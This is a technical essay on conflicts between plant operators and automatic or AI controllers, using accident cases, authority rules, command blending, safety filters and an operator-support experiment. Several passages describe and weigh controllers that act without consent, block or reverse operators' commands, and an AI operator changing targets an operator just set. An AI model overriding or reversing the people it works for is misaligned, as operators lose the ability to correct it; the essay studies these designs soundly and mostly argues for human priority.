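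Newer AI controllers can also conflict with the operator in more ways. In *OperAItor* (2026), a language model acts as the operator of a simulated reactor and distillation column. It can change permitted targets and start equipment, but it cannot replace the ordinary control loops or override the protective system. Several of the test faults stop a pump that has a spare. In a real plant, a controller with these powers could start a spare pump that the operator was keeping idle for a repair, or change a target that the operator had just set.

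### Shell Moerdijk and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* reconstructs the events from the Dutch Safety Board's report. Staff had replaced the catalyst pellets, which speed up the reaction, and were restarting the unit by warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The liquid was supposed to keep all the pellets wet and carry heat away, but its flow was unstable and twice dropped almost to zero in one of the reactors in the hour before the explosion. Dry zones formed and overheated, and the ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst and produce gas.

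The liquid level in a separation vessel then passed its maximum. An automatic protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns waste gas. This also trapped the gas. Heating continued, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle. The reactor exploded, followed 20 seconds later by a separation vessel. The blast and burning pellets injured two people working nearby.

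No equipment failed until the pressure destroyed it. The protection system closed the gas outlet as its designers intended, but the restart needed the outlet open. Leveson asks whether the operators noticed the closure and why they did not respond, but could not get answers after the official investigation had ended. This was mode confusion if the operators believed that gas was still reaching the flare, but a design problem if they knew it was not and had no way to release it. The evidence does establish that continued heating and the automatic shutdown, each with its own purpose, combined to raise the pressure.

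The conflict itself is better documented on the Boeing 737 MAX. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too high. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from one such sensor activated MCAS in two crashes that killed 346 people. The pilots could raise the nose, but MCAS then pushed it down again on the same false reading, much as the vessel's loop cancels each of the operator's corrections. Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash, so that crew had little chance of recognising what it was doing.

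The comparison with the 737 MAX has limits. The vessel's operator has a separate gauge, many minutes to respond to the slow fault and an independent trip at 2.0 m. The pilots had very little time and no equivalent of closing the inlet and stopping safely. A process plant is more like the 737 MAX when a fault develops quickly, when the controller uses a single sensor and when stopping is dangerous.

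### Signs in the trends and logs

Each kind of conflict leaves different traces in a plant's records.

| Conflict | In the trends | In the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Two readings of the same quantity move apart | Operator asks for a local reading or a sensor check |
| Interpretation | Nothing until somebody acts | Operator rejects advice or records a different cause |
| Opposed correction | The two outputs mirror each other while the valve returns to its old position | Repeated commands in opposite directions |
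| Doubled correction | The level reverses and passes through the setpoint | Two commands in the same direction, close together |
| Mode confusion | A command or setpoint changes and the equipment does not follow | An earlier mode change, then the same command several times |

The faulty transmitter is easiest to detect while it is drifting. As the true level rises from 1.0 to 1.3 m, the vessel gains 1.2 cubic metres of liquid, so the flow meters show more liquid entering than leaving while the level reading stays flat. Once the level settles, inflow and outflow match again, and only a second level measurement reveals the error.

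Opposed correction can disappear from the records if the plant stores only the valve's position. On the vessel, the valve always returns to 50 per cent, although the operator's correction has grown to 40 points and the loop's output has shrunk to 10 per cent. The plant needs to store both contributions and the actual position separately, and record who or what issued each command. It also needs synchronised clocks and frequent enough samples, because if it saves one value a minute, nobody can later tell which of two commands 20 s apart came first.

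A command can appear to have no effect for several reasons. In an accident timeline published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a control room operator tried to open a valve, but the flow meter showed no flow. The operator asked a colleague outside to check whether somebody had closed the manual valves on the same line. In the records, closed manual valves would look much like a control loop in the wrong mode, a stuck valve or a failed flow meter.

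Interpretation conflicts are the hardest to find, because the evidence is in what the operator did at the screen. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) lists useful records, including alarm acknowledgements and response times, and cites research that classified operators' workload from the displays they opened and the values they entered. It adds that few researchers have used such data to predict errors. The records are also ambiguous, because an operator who acknowledged an alarm may have understood it, misunderstood it or only wanted to stop the noise.

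## Setting authority when both can move the same equipment

A simple rule would prevent the doubled correction in the slow fault. When the controller moves the valve, its advice to the operator expires, and the system rejects any later command based on that advice. Engineers need to write such rules before the system goes into service, because there is no time during a fault to decide whose command takes priority.

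The rules below are ordered from least to most machine authority. The times start when the controller detects the vessel's fast fault at 1.05 m, with 190 s left before the trip. They assume the same steps as the earlier time budgets.

| Rule | If the operator does not respond | Detection to effect | Result in the fast fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing happens | 330 s | Trip |
| Action after consent | Nothing happens | 310 s | Trip |
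| Action unless vetoed within 30 s | Controller acts | 130 s | Level peaks at 1.70 m |
| Free action within limits | Controller acts | 100 s | Level peaks at 1.55 m |
| Machine override | Controller acts, and can also reverse the operator's command | 100 s | Level peaks at 1.55 m |

### Advice and consent

If the AI only gives advice, a wrong diagnosis has no effect unless the operator acts on it. The drawback is that this takes 330 s, most of which the operator spends checking.

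Refusing advice can be less safe than following it. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) gives an example from TCAS, a system that advises one crew to climb and the other to descend when two aircraft come too close. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew descended as advised and the other descended against advice to climb. When a controller advises the operators of two process units at once, the safety of each operator's action likewise depends on what the other does, so each needs to see whether the other has complied.

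Under the consent rule, the controller prepares the move and carries it out once the operator approves. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the example of an "Execute" button for each block of automatic actions. On the vessel, pressing a button might take 10 s, rather than the 30 s it takes to approve the advice and enter a command. The time saved hardly matters, but the button removes typing errors.

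The trade-off is that the software can now move the valve. Choi and Kim call this step the tipping point of their six-level scale, because the operator goes from controlling the plant to approving the software's actions, and the designer has more to test.

Requiring the operator's consent fails when approval becomes a habit or when the plant changes while the operator is checking a proposal. In the slow fault, the right correction is 4 points of valve opening. If the surplus doubles during the check, approving that correction leaves the level rising at 3 cm a minute, and the operator may think the problem is solved. A proposal should therefore expire when its underlying measurements change.

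### Action unless the operator objects

Under this arrangement, the controller announces a move and makes it unless the operator refuses within a set time. Necessary moves no longer have to wait for an operator who is absent or overloaded, and the operator can still stop a bad move if they are paying attention.

The veto is effective only if the window gives the operator enough time to check the controller's move. In the fast fault, the window can be at most 90 s, since the controller needs 10 s to decide and the valve 90 s to take effect. If the operator's check takes a median of 180 s, with the wide spread of response times used earlier, only 5 per cent of operators would finish within a 30 s window and 26 per cent within 90 s. The rest would either let the move go ahead unchecked or refuse it on instinct. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, notes that machines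 can make decisions faster than people can approve them, so the person nominally in charge may not have effective control during an incident.

The veto is useful in the slow fault, where about 92 per cent of operators would respond within the 1,000 s that the earlier arrangement allows.

The names of these rules can mislead. Choi and Kim call this one "exception" and match it to "operation by exception" on the scale that the US nuclear regulator uses. But *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) defines operation by exception as automation that runs by itself until it meets specified circumstances, when operators must approve critical decisions. If nobody answers, a critical action goes ahead under Choi and Kim's rule but waits under the 2010 definition, so a specification should state which will happen and not rely on the name.

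### Free action within limits

A controller that is free to act moves the valve immediately and reports the move. The engineers control it through the limits they set, and a suitable limit is hard to find on the vessel.

Cancelling the fast fault takes 40 points of valve opening. If the limit is 20 points, the controller cancels only half the surplus, and the trip comes at 290 s instead of 200 s. The operator then has 120 s after the alarm, instead of 30 s, to command the rest of the opening. A 40-point limit stops the rise completely, but if a false reading makes the controller open the valve that far, the vessel empties from its normal level in 200 s. One compromise is to allow the first 20 points on a single measurement and the rest only when the level trend and the flow meters both show a surplus.

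Limits on measured quantities give no protection when the measurement is wrong. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow operator*, describe an accident at an air-separation plant in Nanjing that cools air until it can be distilled into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. A predictive controller ran the changes in oxygen output while the operators supervised. During one change, an engineer recalibrated an important instrument, which then read about 2.6 per cent below the true value. The controller responded to the false reading, and nitrogen began to block the argon column.

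The operators did not understand the controller's unusual moves and stopped it only when an alarm sounded, at 97 per cent on the blockage indicator. Their own corrections were slow, and the indicator fell below 92 per cent, the level at which production has to stop. The accident lasted six hours and seriously affected the steelworks that used the oxygen. Letting the controller act freely had worked well most of the time, so the operators had little experience of stopping it.

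### Overriding the operator

A controller with override authority can act when the operator has failed to, or block or reverse what the operator has done. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make the case for it with probabilities. In their example a driver has not braked although the car ahead is slowing rapidly. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes, and in either case it must first recognise the danger and recognise that the driver is not responding. If errors in these two judgements are independent, then

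P(accident prevented by a warning) = D × N × R

P(accident prevented by automatic action) = D × N

where D is the probability of recognising the danger, N the probability of recognising that the driver is not acting, and R the probability that the driver responds to the warning. Since R cannot exceed 1, automatic action prevents at least as many accidents. Both kinds of support are equally likely to occur when there is no danger, but unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, whereas an unnecessary warning mainly damages trust.

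The same formulas give the vessel's gain if we assume that D is 0.95 and N is 0.99, and take R from the earlier estimates of how often the operator responds in time under the wide spread.

| Fault | R | Trip avoided by a warning | Trip avoided by automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.975 | 92% | 94% |
| Fast | 0.16 | 15% | 94% |

Suppose there are ten false detections for every real fault and a false warning costs nothing. For the slow fault, automatic action is worthwhile only if a trip costs more than about 425 times as much as an unnecessary valve movement. For the fast fault, it needs to cost only about 13 times as much. The argument for machine authority therefore depends on the speed of the fault and on the rate of false detections, which a plant has to measure.

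Some override systems act only after a warning has failed. Inagaki describes one in combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but takes control and flies the manoeuvre if the pilot does not respond.

Blocking an operator's action is harder to justify than acting when the operator has failed to, because the operator may have a good reason. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways of stopping a driver from changing lanes into the path of a faster car. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can overcome it with more force. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. If an operator tried to close the vessel's outlet while the level was rising, soft protection could ask for a second confirmation. Hard protection would refuse the command, and the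 downstream tank that the operator was trying to protect might then overflow.

### Splitting, adding and weighting commands

The rules so far assume that one command reaches the valve at a time. If two arrive and nobody has decided which takes priority, the outcome depends on how the equipment happens to respond. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot kept trying to land without properly cancelling that mode. According to Inagaki, the automation treated the pilot's force as a disturbance and used the stabiliser to oppose it, while the pilot pushed harder on the elevator. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

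The simplest way to prevent conflicts is to assign each valve to either the operator or the controller. *Human-in-the-Loop* (2020), a conference paper on predictive control, has the operator control some outputs and the predictive controller handle the rest, with its model changed to match. Yang and colleagues apply this to individual valves when training operators on a simulated air-separation plant. The operator ticks which of ten variables the controller should keep, and the model sets the effect of the others to zero.

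Setting a valve's effect to zero in the model stops the controller from planning to move that valve. But the controller also can't predict the effect of the operator's moves, so it reacts only after they have disturbed the process. It would be better to keep the effect in the model and remove only the controller's permission to move the valve. If an operator then raised the inflow to the vessel by 0.002 cubic metres per second, the controller could open the outlet by 4 points before the level rose.

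Even when the operator and the controller move different valves, each affects the part of the process the other is controlling. In one of the training exercises, a novice took over the oxygen product valve while the controller ran the other nine variables. The oxygen flow did not rise in step with the air and nitrogen flows, and the argon content began to fluctuate.

If both sides must command the same valve, the control system can add the commands. This is how the vessel's operator and controller end up opening the valve by 8 points when 4 are enough. Alternatively, it can weight them:

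u = w × u_H + (1 − w) × u_A

where u_H is the operator's command, u_A the controller's, and w a number from 0 to 1. With w at 0.5, two requests for 4 points give 4 points, so averaging cures the double correction. *Human-in-the-Loop* reaches a similar compromise inside the predictive controller, by adding a penalty for departing from the operator's suggested input. A tuning number sets how heavily that suggestion counts.

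Weighted commands are common in powered wheelchairs and other robots. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) lists many rules of thumb for choosing the weights, based on factors such as confidence in the robot's path, smoothness and the operator's reliability. Switching control from one side to the other is the special case in which the weight w is always 0 or 1 (*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, 2019).

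### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

A compressor might be safe when stopped or running at 60 per cent flow, but unstable when running below 40 per cent, where gas can repeatedly flow backwards through the machine and damage it. Suppose the operator tries to stop the compressor while the controller sets it to 60 per cent. Either command is safe on its own, but averaging them would run the compressor at 30 per cent, in the unstable range.

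Changing the weights does not remove the problem. If the operator's weight is w, the blended flow is 60 × (1 − w) per cent, which is at least 40 per cent only if w is one third or less. Any larger weight gives an unsafe flow unless w is 1, which stops the compressor.

Averaging two safe settings gives another safe setting when the safe settings form one unbroken range. In several dimensions, the safe set must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe points stays inside it. The compressor's safe settings have a gap, so the average of two safe settings can be unsafe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) notes that blending a safe command from each side can also make a robot collide, and that designers may find it very hard to predict when. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also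 traces this failure to a nonconvex safe set.

For equipment like the compressor, the system should carry out one side's command in full. Gradually shifting weight from one side's command to the other's during a handover has the same flaw, because it holds the machine in the unstable range. A normal start also crosses that range, but it does so quickly and recirculates gas to keep the flow up.

### Filtering the controller's command

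A safety filter checks a command before it reaches the equipment and changes it as little as possible to satisfy stated constraints. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, add the pilot's and the automation's commands but filter only the automation's. At each moment the filter solves

minimise (y − y₀)² subject to db/dt + γ × b ≥ 0

where y₀ is what the automation asked for and y is what it gets. The barrier function b is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and γ is a positive tuning number. The constraint lets the system approach the edge, but only more and more slowly. Uzun and Yildiz use three such constraints and build them so that y = 0 always satisfies all of them. The filter can therefore always find an answer, and switching the automation off is always permissible.

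Their main concern is that a fault could shift the filter's limits. If the permitted range depends on how the aircraft is flying, faulty assistance changes the flight and therefore the range. To avoid this, they run a model of the pilot and aircraft without assistance alongside the real pilot and aircraft. Two constraints keep the pilot's workload, which they calculate from the size and speed of the control movements, within a range based on that model. A third limits how far assistance can move the combined state of pilot and aircraft away from the model.

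The test simulated an F-16 fighter following a changing pitch angle, with a mathematical model in place of the pilot. The table shows the change in tracking error compared with the pilot model alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed in direction | +61.9% | +11.1% |
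| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from faulty assistance, but also more than half of the benefit from good assistance. No person took part in the test, so it doesn't show how a real pilot would react to assistance that keeps changing strength.

The design does not transfer directly to the vessel. It limits workload and deviation from the unassisted path, not level or pressure, and it assumes that the pilot can keep the aircraft stable alone. In the vessel's fast fault, an operator who has not yet noticed the problem does nothing, so the unassisted path leads to the trip. A limit on deviation would keep the controller close to that path when its help is most needed.

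A filter for the vessel would have to limit the level itself. One possible constraint is

dh/dt ≤ 0.01 × (1.8 − h)

with h in metres and time in seconds. It permits a rise of 30 cm a minute at 1.3 m, 6 cm a minute at 1.7 m, and none at 1.8 m. Because the valve needs 90 s to take effect, the filter has to use the level predicted 90 s ahead. It then steps in at about 1.7 m in the slow fault and as soon as it detects the surplus in the fast one.

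To guarantee this limit, however, the filter must also be able to change the operator's command, or open the valve when the operator has done nothing. The designer must therefore choose between letting the operator switch the controller off at any time and guaranteeing that the filter will always act to hold the level below 1.8 m, unless the operator alone would keep it there. If the valve is already fully open, even the filter cannot hold the level, and only the trip can stop the rise.

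A safety filter does not correct a bad average of the two commands. If the average for the compressor were 30 per cent, the filter would choose 40 per cent, the nearest safe value. An operator might have wanted the compressor stopped because of a gas leak, but it would keep running at the edge of instability.

### Handing over control

A handover passes control of equipment between the controller and the operator. It can disturb the process even if both agree to it, because the controller's stored calculations may not fit the position in which the operator left a valve.

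Suppose the vessel's operator has stopped the slow fault by hand, with the valve at 54 per cent and the level steady at 1.2 m. After 20 minutes the operator switches the PI loop back to automatic. The proportional part adds 10 points to the starting position of 50 per cent. If the integral part has kept summing the error throughout, it adds another 20. The valve then jumps to 80 per cent, and the level starts to fall at almost 20 cm a minute.

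Stopping the integral part while the loop is in manual reduces the jump but does not remove it, since the valve still moves to 60 per cent. The loop also has to match its output to the actual valve position before the switch:

integral part = valve position − u₀ − K × e

Here the result is 54 − 50 − 10 = −6 points. The valve stays at 54 per cent when the loop takes over, then opens by about one point a minute at first, which lowers the level gently. The integral part should also stop growing whenever the valve is fully open or fully closed. A predictive controller similarly needs to start its plan from the actual valve position and update its estimate of the surplus.

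When control passes to the operator, the manual setting should start at the present valve position, but that position may be only one step in the controller's unfinished plan. After a fast fault, for example, the operator takes over with the valve at 90 per cent. If the surplus then ends, the vessel empties from 1.55 m in just over five minutes unless the operator closes the valve again.

Inagaki describes a 1985 case in which an engine failed on a Boeing 747 near San Francisco. The autopilot held the aircraft against the uneven thrust while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, its correction disappeared, and the aircraft rolled and dived from 41,000 feet to 9,500 before he regained control. A plant's screen should therefore show how much correction the controller is applying before the operator takes over.

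Both sides also have to agree on who has control. On the vessel, a handover could follow these steps:

1. One side requests it, and the screen shows the level, its trend, the valve position and the estimated surplus.
2. The receiving side matches its output to the valve.
3. The receiving side accepts. Until then, the other side keeps control.
4. The system switches, rejects further commands from the former owner and records the time.
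5. The new owner checks that the valve follows a command.

If nobody accepts control, or the controller has failed and cannot keep it, the plant needs a default, such as running the PI loop at its normal setpoint.

In Yang and colleagues' air-separation trainer, a novice can easily lose control when changing the oxygen output by 5 per cent, because the change normally requires 80 to 100 actions and must take no more than 20 minutes. The trainee can then hand all the variables to a "safety supervisor", a predictive controller that recalculates every half minute. It continues from the state the trainee left and keeps control until the trainee asks for it back.

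In the published example, the trainee had raised the oxygen flow much faster than the air and nitrogen flows. Because the process responds slowly, the argon content kept rising for a while after the supervisor took over, then returned to normal. The trainee then resumed control. An operator who sees no improvement in the first few minutes may be tempted to take control back too early. The controller's calculation limits the size of each valve movement, which should also limit any jump when control switches, though the example doesn't isolate that effect.

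In another mode of the same trainer, the controller deliberately makes mistakes and the trainee has to take over. Two novices each tried three such tasks, and the quickest takeover came 114 s after the mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the process, which is slow to show the effect of a wrong decision. The novice who had trained with the controller took over earlier than the one who had learned from an experienced operator, but one person in each group is too few to establish a difference. On the vessel, a takeover after 114 s plus the valve's 90 s would total 204 s, which is longer than the 200 s between the start of the fast fault and the trip.

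### Whose command should prevail

Wen argues that AI should not at present have priority over people, because it makes no value judgements. O'Hara and colleagues likewise recommend that staff generally be in charge of the automation and able to redirect it, stop it and take over. The practical argument for this is that plant operators can learn things no instrument measures, and can weigh a lost batch against a risk to someone working outside.

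The opposing argument is that authority is of little use to operators who have no time to exercise it. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, used a probabilistic analysis of large supervised systems to argue against always requiring human control. Taking into account operators who distrust warnings or misread the situation, Inagaki concluded that responsibility should change with circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it may be unfair to blame people for an accident merely because they had formal authority, if they had almost no time to act. O'Hara and colleagues accept this exception to their principle and give automatic reactor shutdown as an example.

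Choi and Kim seem to recommend the opposite of Inagaki for emergencies. They favor less automation, so that operators keep their authority and stay involved. But they write about reactors that give operators an unusually long time before they must act. One of their two main examples can remove heat for 72 hours without operator action. The two recommendations are compatible if the choice between them depends on how much time is available.

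Operators may still resist automation that takes over when time is short. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) considers such automation necessary and effective for safety, but does not assume that people will accept it, and studies how they rate their trust in it.

Wen also suggests referring a conflict to a third person outside the pair. This could help against sabotage or a stubborn misdiagnosis, neither of which human priority prevents. But referral takes time. Suppose the vessel's operator rejects the controller's advice 210 s after detection, and a shift supervisor needs seven minutes to hear both explanations and decide. Adding the valve's 90 s brings the total to 720 s. In the slow fault, the level would peak at 1.41 m, just above the alarm, but the fast fault would have caused a trip long before then. The supervisor also needs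 independent information, such as a gauge reading, or they will merely repeat one side's mistake.

The system could choose a response according to risk instead of following a priority fixed in advance. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) adapts the ways people settle conflicts with each other for use by an AI system. Its mathematical model quantifies the risk of a conflict and identifies strategies for reducing it, and Wen and Khan apply the model to a two-phase separator. Unlike a fixed priority, this approach can distinguish a harmless disagreement from a dangerous one. However, it depends on an accurate measure of risk, and Wen's earlier measures relied on arbitrary scales and could miss two corrections in the same direction.

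A risk score can also leave out an important part of the plant. In the phone call example, the level is 1.3 m and the surplus is 0.002 cubic metres per second. If the operator closes the outlet by 10 points to protect the downstream tank, the vessel reaches its trip in 400 s. A score based only on the vessel would favour the controller, which would open the valve. But the vessel has a trip, and the downstream tank may not. If it doesn't, the operator should have priority, because losing production in the vessel is better than overflowing the tank.

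On the vessel, the controller already switches from advising to acting when 900 s remain before the trip. Three rules would settle who prevails:

- If the operator rejects the advice while more than 900 s remain and the controller still predicts a trip, the shift supervisor decides.
- Once the controller has taken the valve, the operator can take it back with a confirmed command.
- After that, the controller may warn the operator but cannot move the valve again until the operator returns control.

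In the phone-call case, the controller would reopen the outlet once, and the operator would take the valve back and close it. The last rule prevents the repeated interventions that the 737 MAX crews faced. But if an operator takes the valve back by mistake, the controller will not intervene again. On this vessel the mistake causes a shutdown, provided that the trip works. The designer would need a different last rule where stopping is itself dangerous.

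## Presenting advice so that operators can use and question it

In the slow fault, the vessel's operator has up to 1,000 s to accept or reject the controller's advice before the controller acts. That time is useful only if the advice contains something the operator can check. A message such as "Open the outlet valve by 4 points" gives the operator nothing to check, so the operator has to either trust it or diagnose the fault from scratch.

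### Good and bad advice about a faulty transmitter

The vessel's faulty level transmitter makes a good test of advice, because the obvious recommendation is wrong. Suppose the transmitter has drifted to 0.3 m low over the past hour, so that the true level is 1.3 m while the reading is still 1.0 m. A bad recommendation would be:

"Vessel level abnormal. Open outlet valve by 10 points. Confidence 92%."

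The operator can't tell from this whether the level is high or the reading is wrong, and the percentage doesn't show what else might explain the problem. If the operator follows the advice, the loop cancels the correction in about half an hour. Good advice would contain the following.

| Part | Advice |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The level reading has stayed at 1.0 m for an hour, but the flow meters show 1.2 m³ more entering than leaving |
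| Suspected cause | The level transmitter reads about 0.3 m low, or the two flow meters disagree by about 1.3 per cent |
| Proposed action | Have somebody read the gauge beside the vessel. If it shows about 1.3 m, lower the setpoint to 0.7 m, leave the loop in automatic and request a repair |
| Expected effect | The reading falls to 0.7 m in about 5 minutes, dips some 4 cm lower and settles within 25 minutes |
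| Valid | For 10 minutes, while the loop is in automatic and nobody has adjusted the transmitter |
| Wrong if | The gauge shows about 1.0 m. In that case leave the setpoint alone and check the flow meters |

The gauge is essential because lowering the setpoint produces the same trend on the screen whichever instrument is at fault. If the flow meters were wrong, the reading would still fall to 0.7 m on schedule, and so would the true level. Seeing the expected effect lets the operator confirm that the loop and valve are working, but not that the diagnosis is correct.

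The message also has to state how weak the evidence is. With the valve half open, about 90 cubic metres flow through the vessel in an hour, so a small error in either flow meter could account for the missing 1.2 cubic metres. The limit is ten minutes because a transmitter that keeps drifting at the same rate will be another 5 cm out by then.

The high-level alarm also needs to be reset until the repair, so that it sounds at a reading of 1.1 m, which corresponds to a true level of 1.4 m. Afterwards somebody has to restore both the alarm and the setpoint, or the loop will hold the vessel at 0.7 m.

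Nobody could read all this during the fast fault. Even in a slow fault, the screen should show the check and the action first and keep the rest one click away.

### How a tested adviser reaches its recommendation

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an advisory controller for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Its main part is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities linking measurements, faults and consequences that also includes the operator's possible decisions and the cost of each outcome. The network repeats for each of the next ten minutes, so it can predict the effects of a decision.

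It detects a fault by looking for measurements that seldom occur together:

conflict = ln[ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … ÷ P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

where each e is a piece of evidence. A result above zero means that the combination is less likely than it would be if the measurements were unrelated. The program then adds possible faults to the evidence one by one, and a fault that brings the result below zero is a candidate explanation.

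Suppose that a steady level reading on the vessel has a probability of 0.9 and a surplus on the flow meters has a probability of 0.1, but the probability of both together is only 0.002. The conflict is ln(0.09 ÷ 0.002), or 3.8. Now suppose that one transmitter in a hundred is stuck, and that a stuck transmitter always gives a steady reading. The probability of a stuck transmitter, a steady reading and a surplus together is 0.001. Including the stuck transmitter reduces the conflict to ln(0.0009 ÷ 0.001), or −0.1, so it explains the mismatch.

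To choose an action, the program calculates the expected utility of each option a:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

where h is a possible outcome and U its value, usually a cost. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. An action that cuts the chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is then worth $900.

The network recommends a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator), picks an exact value, such as 5.6. The screen shows that value only if it lies inside the network's range, and otherwise shows the range alone. This is a sensible way to limit a program whose reasoning nobody can inspect, but it does not protect against the network diagnosing the wrong fault and recommending the wrong range.

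The network can identify the wrong fault at first. When the main nitrogen supply fails, it initially attributes the problem to the automatic control, and identifies the supply only if the mismatch persists at a new evaluation ten seconds later. An operator who acted on the first message would need to see clearly that the advice had changed.

### Four kinds of support, three faults

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that tested this adviser. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with some doctoral students, professors and others. The researchers divided them equally among four groups, each with more support than the one before.

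| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

After 30 to 45 minutes of training, everyone faced the same three faults:

- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
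- The tank's main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to keep the pressure from falling too far.
- A temperature control in the heat recovery section failed and set off a flood of alarms. The control room could not repair it, so the participant had to call the supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating for up to 18 minutes while a field operator worked on the fault.

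Because the order never changed, any effect of the reactor fault's difficulty can't be separated from the effects of practice and tiredness. The test also favoured the adviser. Mietkiewicz and colleagues could not model the whole plant, so they built a separate small network for the reactor fault. Participants never faced a fault that the adviser's designers had not foreseen, and the researchers did not deliberately include any wrong advice.

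The papers on the experiment use different subsets of the participants. *Managing the unexpected* uses data from 87 people to compare all four groups (22, 23, 21 and 21). Mietkiewicz and colleagues compare what appear to be groups 3 and 4, but give their sizes as 23 and 25, which doesn't fit an equal split of 92 participants. Their timings come from 21 people in each group. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report a total of 47 people in two groups whose sizes also add up to 48. These discrepancies are too small to change the main results. More importantly, all the papers describe a single experiment, so agreement between them is not replication.

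### Faster on simple faults, no better in the alarm flood

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that AI advice made participants much quicker to switch the affected control to manual after the start of the two nitrogen faults.

| Fault | Without AI advice | With AI advice | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
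| Reactor temperature | 190 s | 117 s | No |

According to *Managing the unexpected*, people with AI advice also restored the tank pressure sooner and set off fewer alarms in both nitrogen faults. But the advice could appear before the first alarm, so these participants had a head start. An early warning without a diagnosis or recommendation might have saved some of the same time, but no group in the experiment received one.

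Despite the difference in speed, the proportion of participants who ended with a shutdown or an overheated reactor did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 for any fault, though the consequences of the nitrogen supply fault were milder with advice.

For the reactor fault, the only significant effect was that people with advice acknowledged more alarms. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list an average response time of 680 s with advice and 788 s without, and treat shorter times as better. However, *Managing the unexpected* defines response time for this fault as how long the participant kept the temperature under control, so longer times would be better. If both papers use the same definition, people with advice did slightly worse, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

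*Managing the unexpected* also estimates the chance of success with two statistical models, which disagree about the reactor fault.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The regression treats the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4, so its estimates tend to rise or fall steadily across the groups. The network does not have this restriction, but with about 21 people in a group, the gap between 52 and 31 per cent is only four or five participants. In direct comparisons of neighbouring groups, only colouring the alarms by priority significantly reduced failures. For a plant that expects alarm floods, this change is much cheaper than the AI advice and has better evidence behind it.

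### Workload and situation awareness

In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' questionnaire, participants with advice reported less frustration, but their overall workload score and their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that the advice reduced workload.

Physical measurements are a little more favourable. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41 participants and found that those given advice had smaller pupils, a common sign of lower mental load. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. The analysis appears to treat each participant's results for the three faults as independent observations, which would overstate the certainty of the pupil result.

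The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, participants rated their own grasp of the situation, and these ratings were similar with and without advice. During the fault, observers asked them three questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Participants with advice scored significantly lower on the questions about what was happening and what would change after their action.

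The comparison isn't entirely fair. People without advice had to say which alarm they should check first and why, while those with advice had to say what the AI system's message was about. Those with advice could also get their question as early as the second minute, while the others typically got theirs around the sixth. For the last question, everyone had to say what would change now that they had acted, and why. The lower scores of those with advice on that question are the best evidence in the experiment that people understood less when they followed advice.

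It is less clear that this loss of understanding led to failures. When *Managing the unexpected* added both the self-ratings and the observers' scores to its model, only the self-ratings helped to predict failure. Those ratings may partly reflect the result, since operators who have just overheated a reactor are unlikely to say they understood the situation well.

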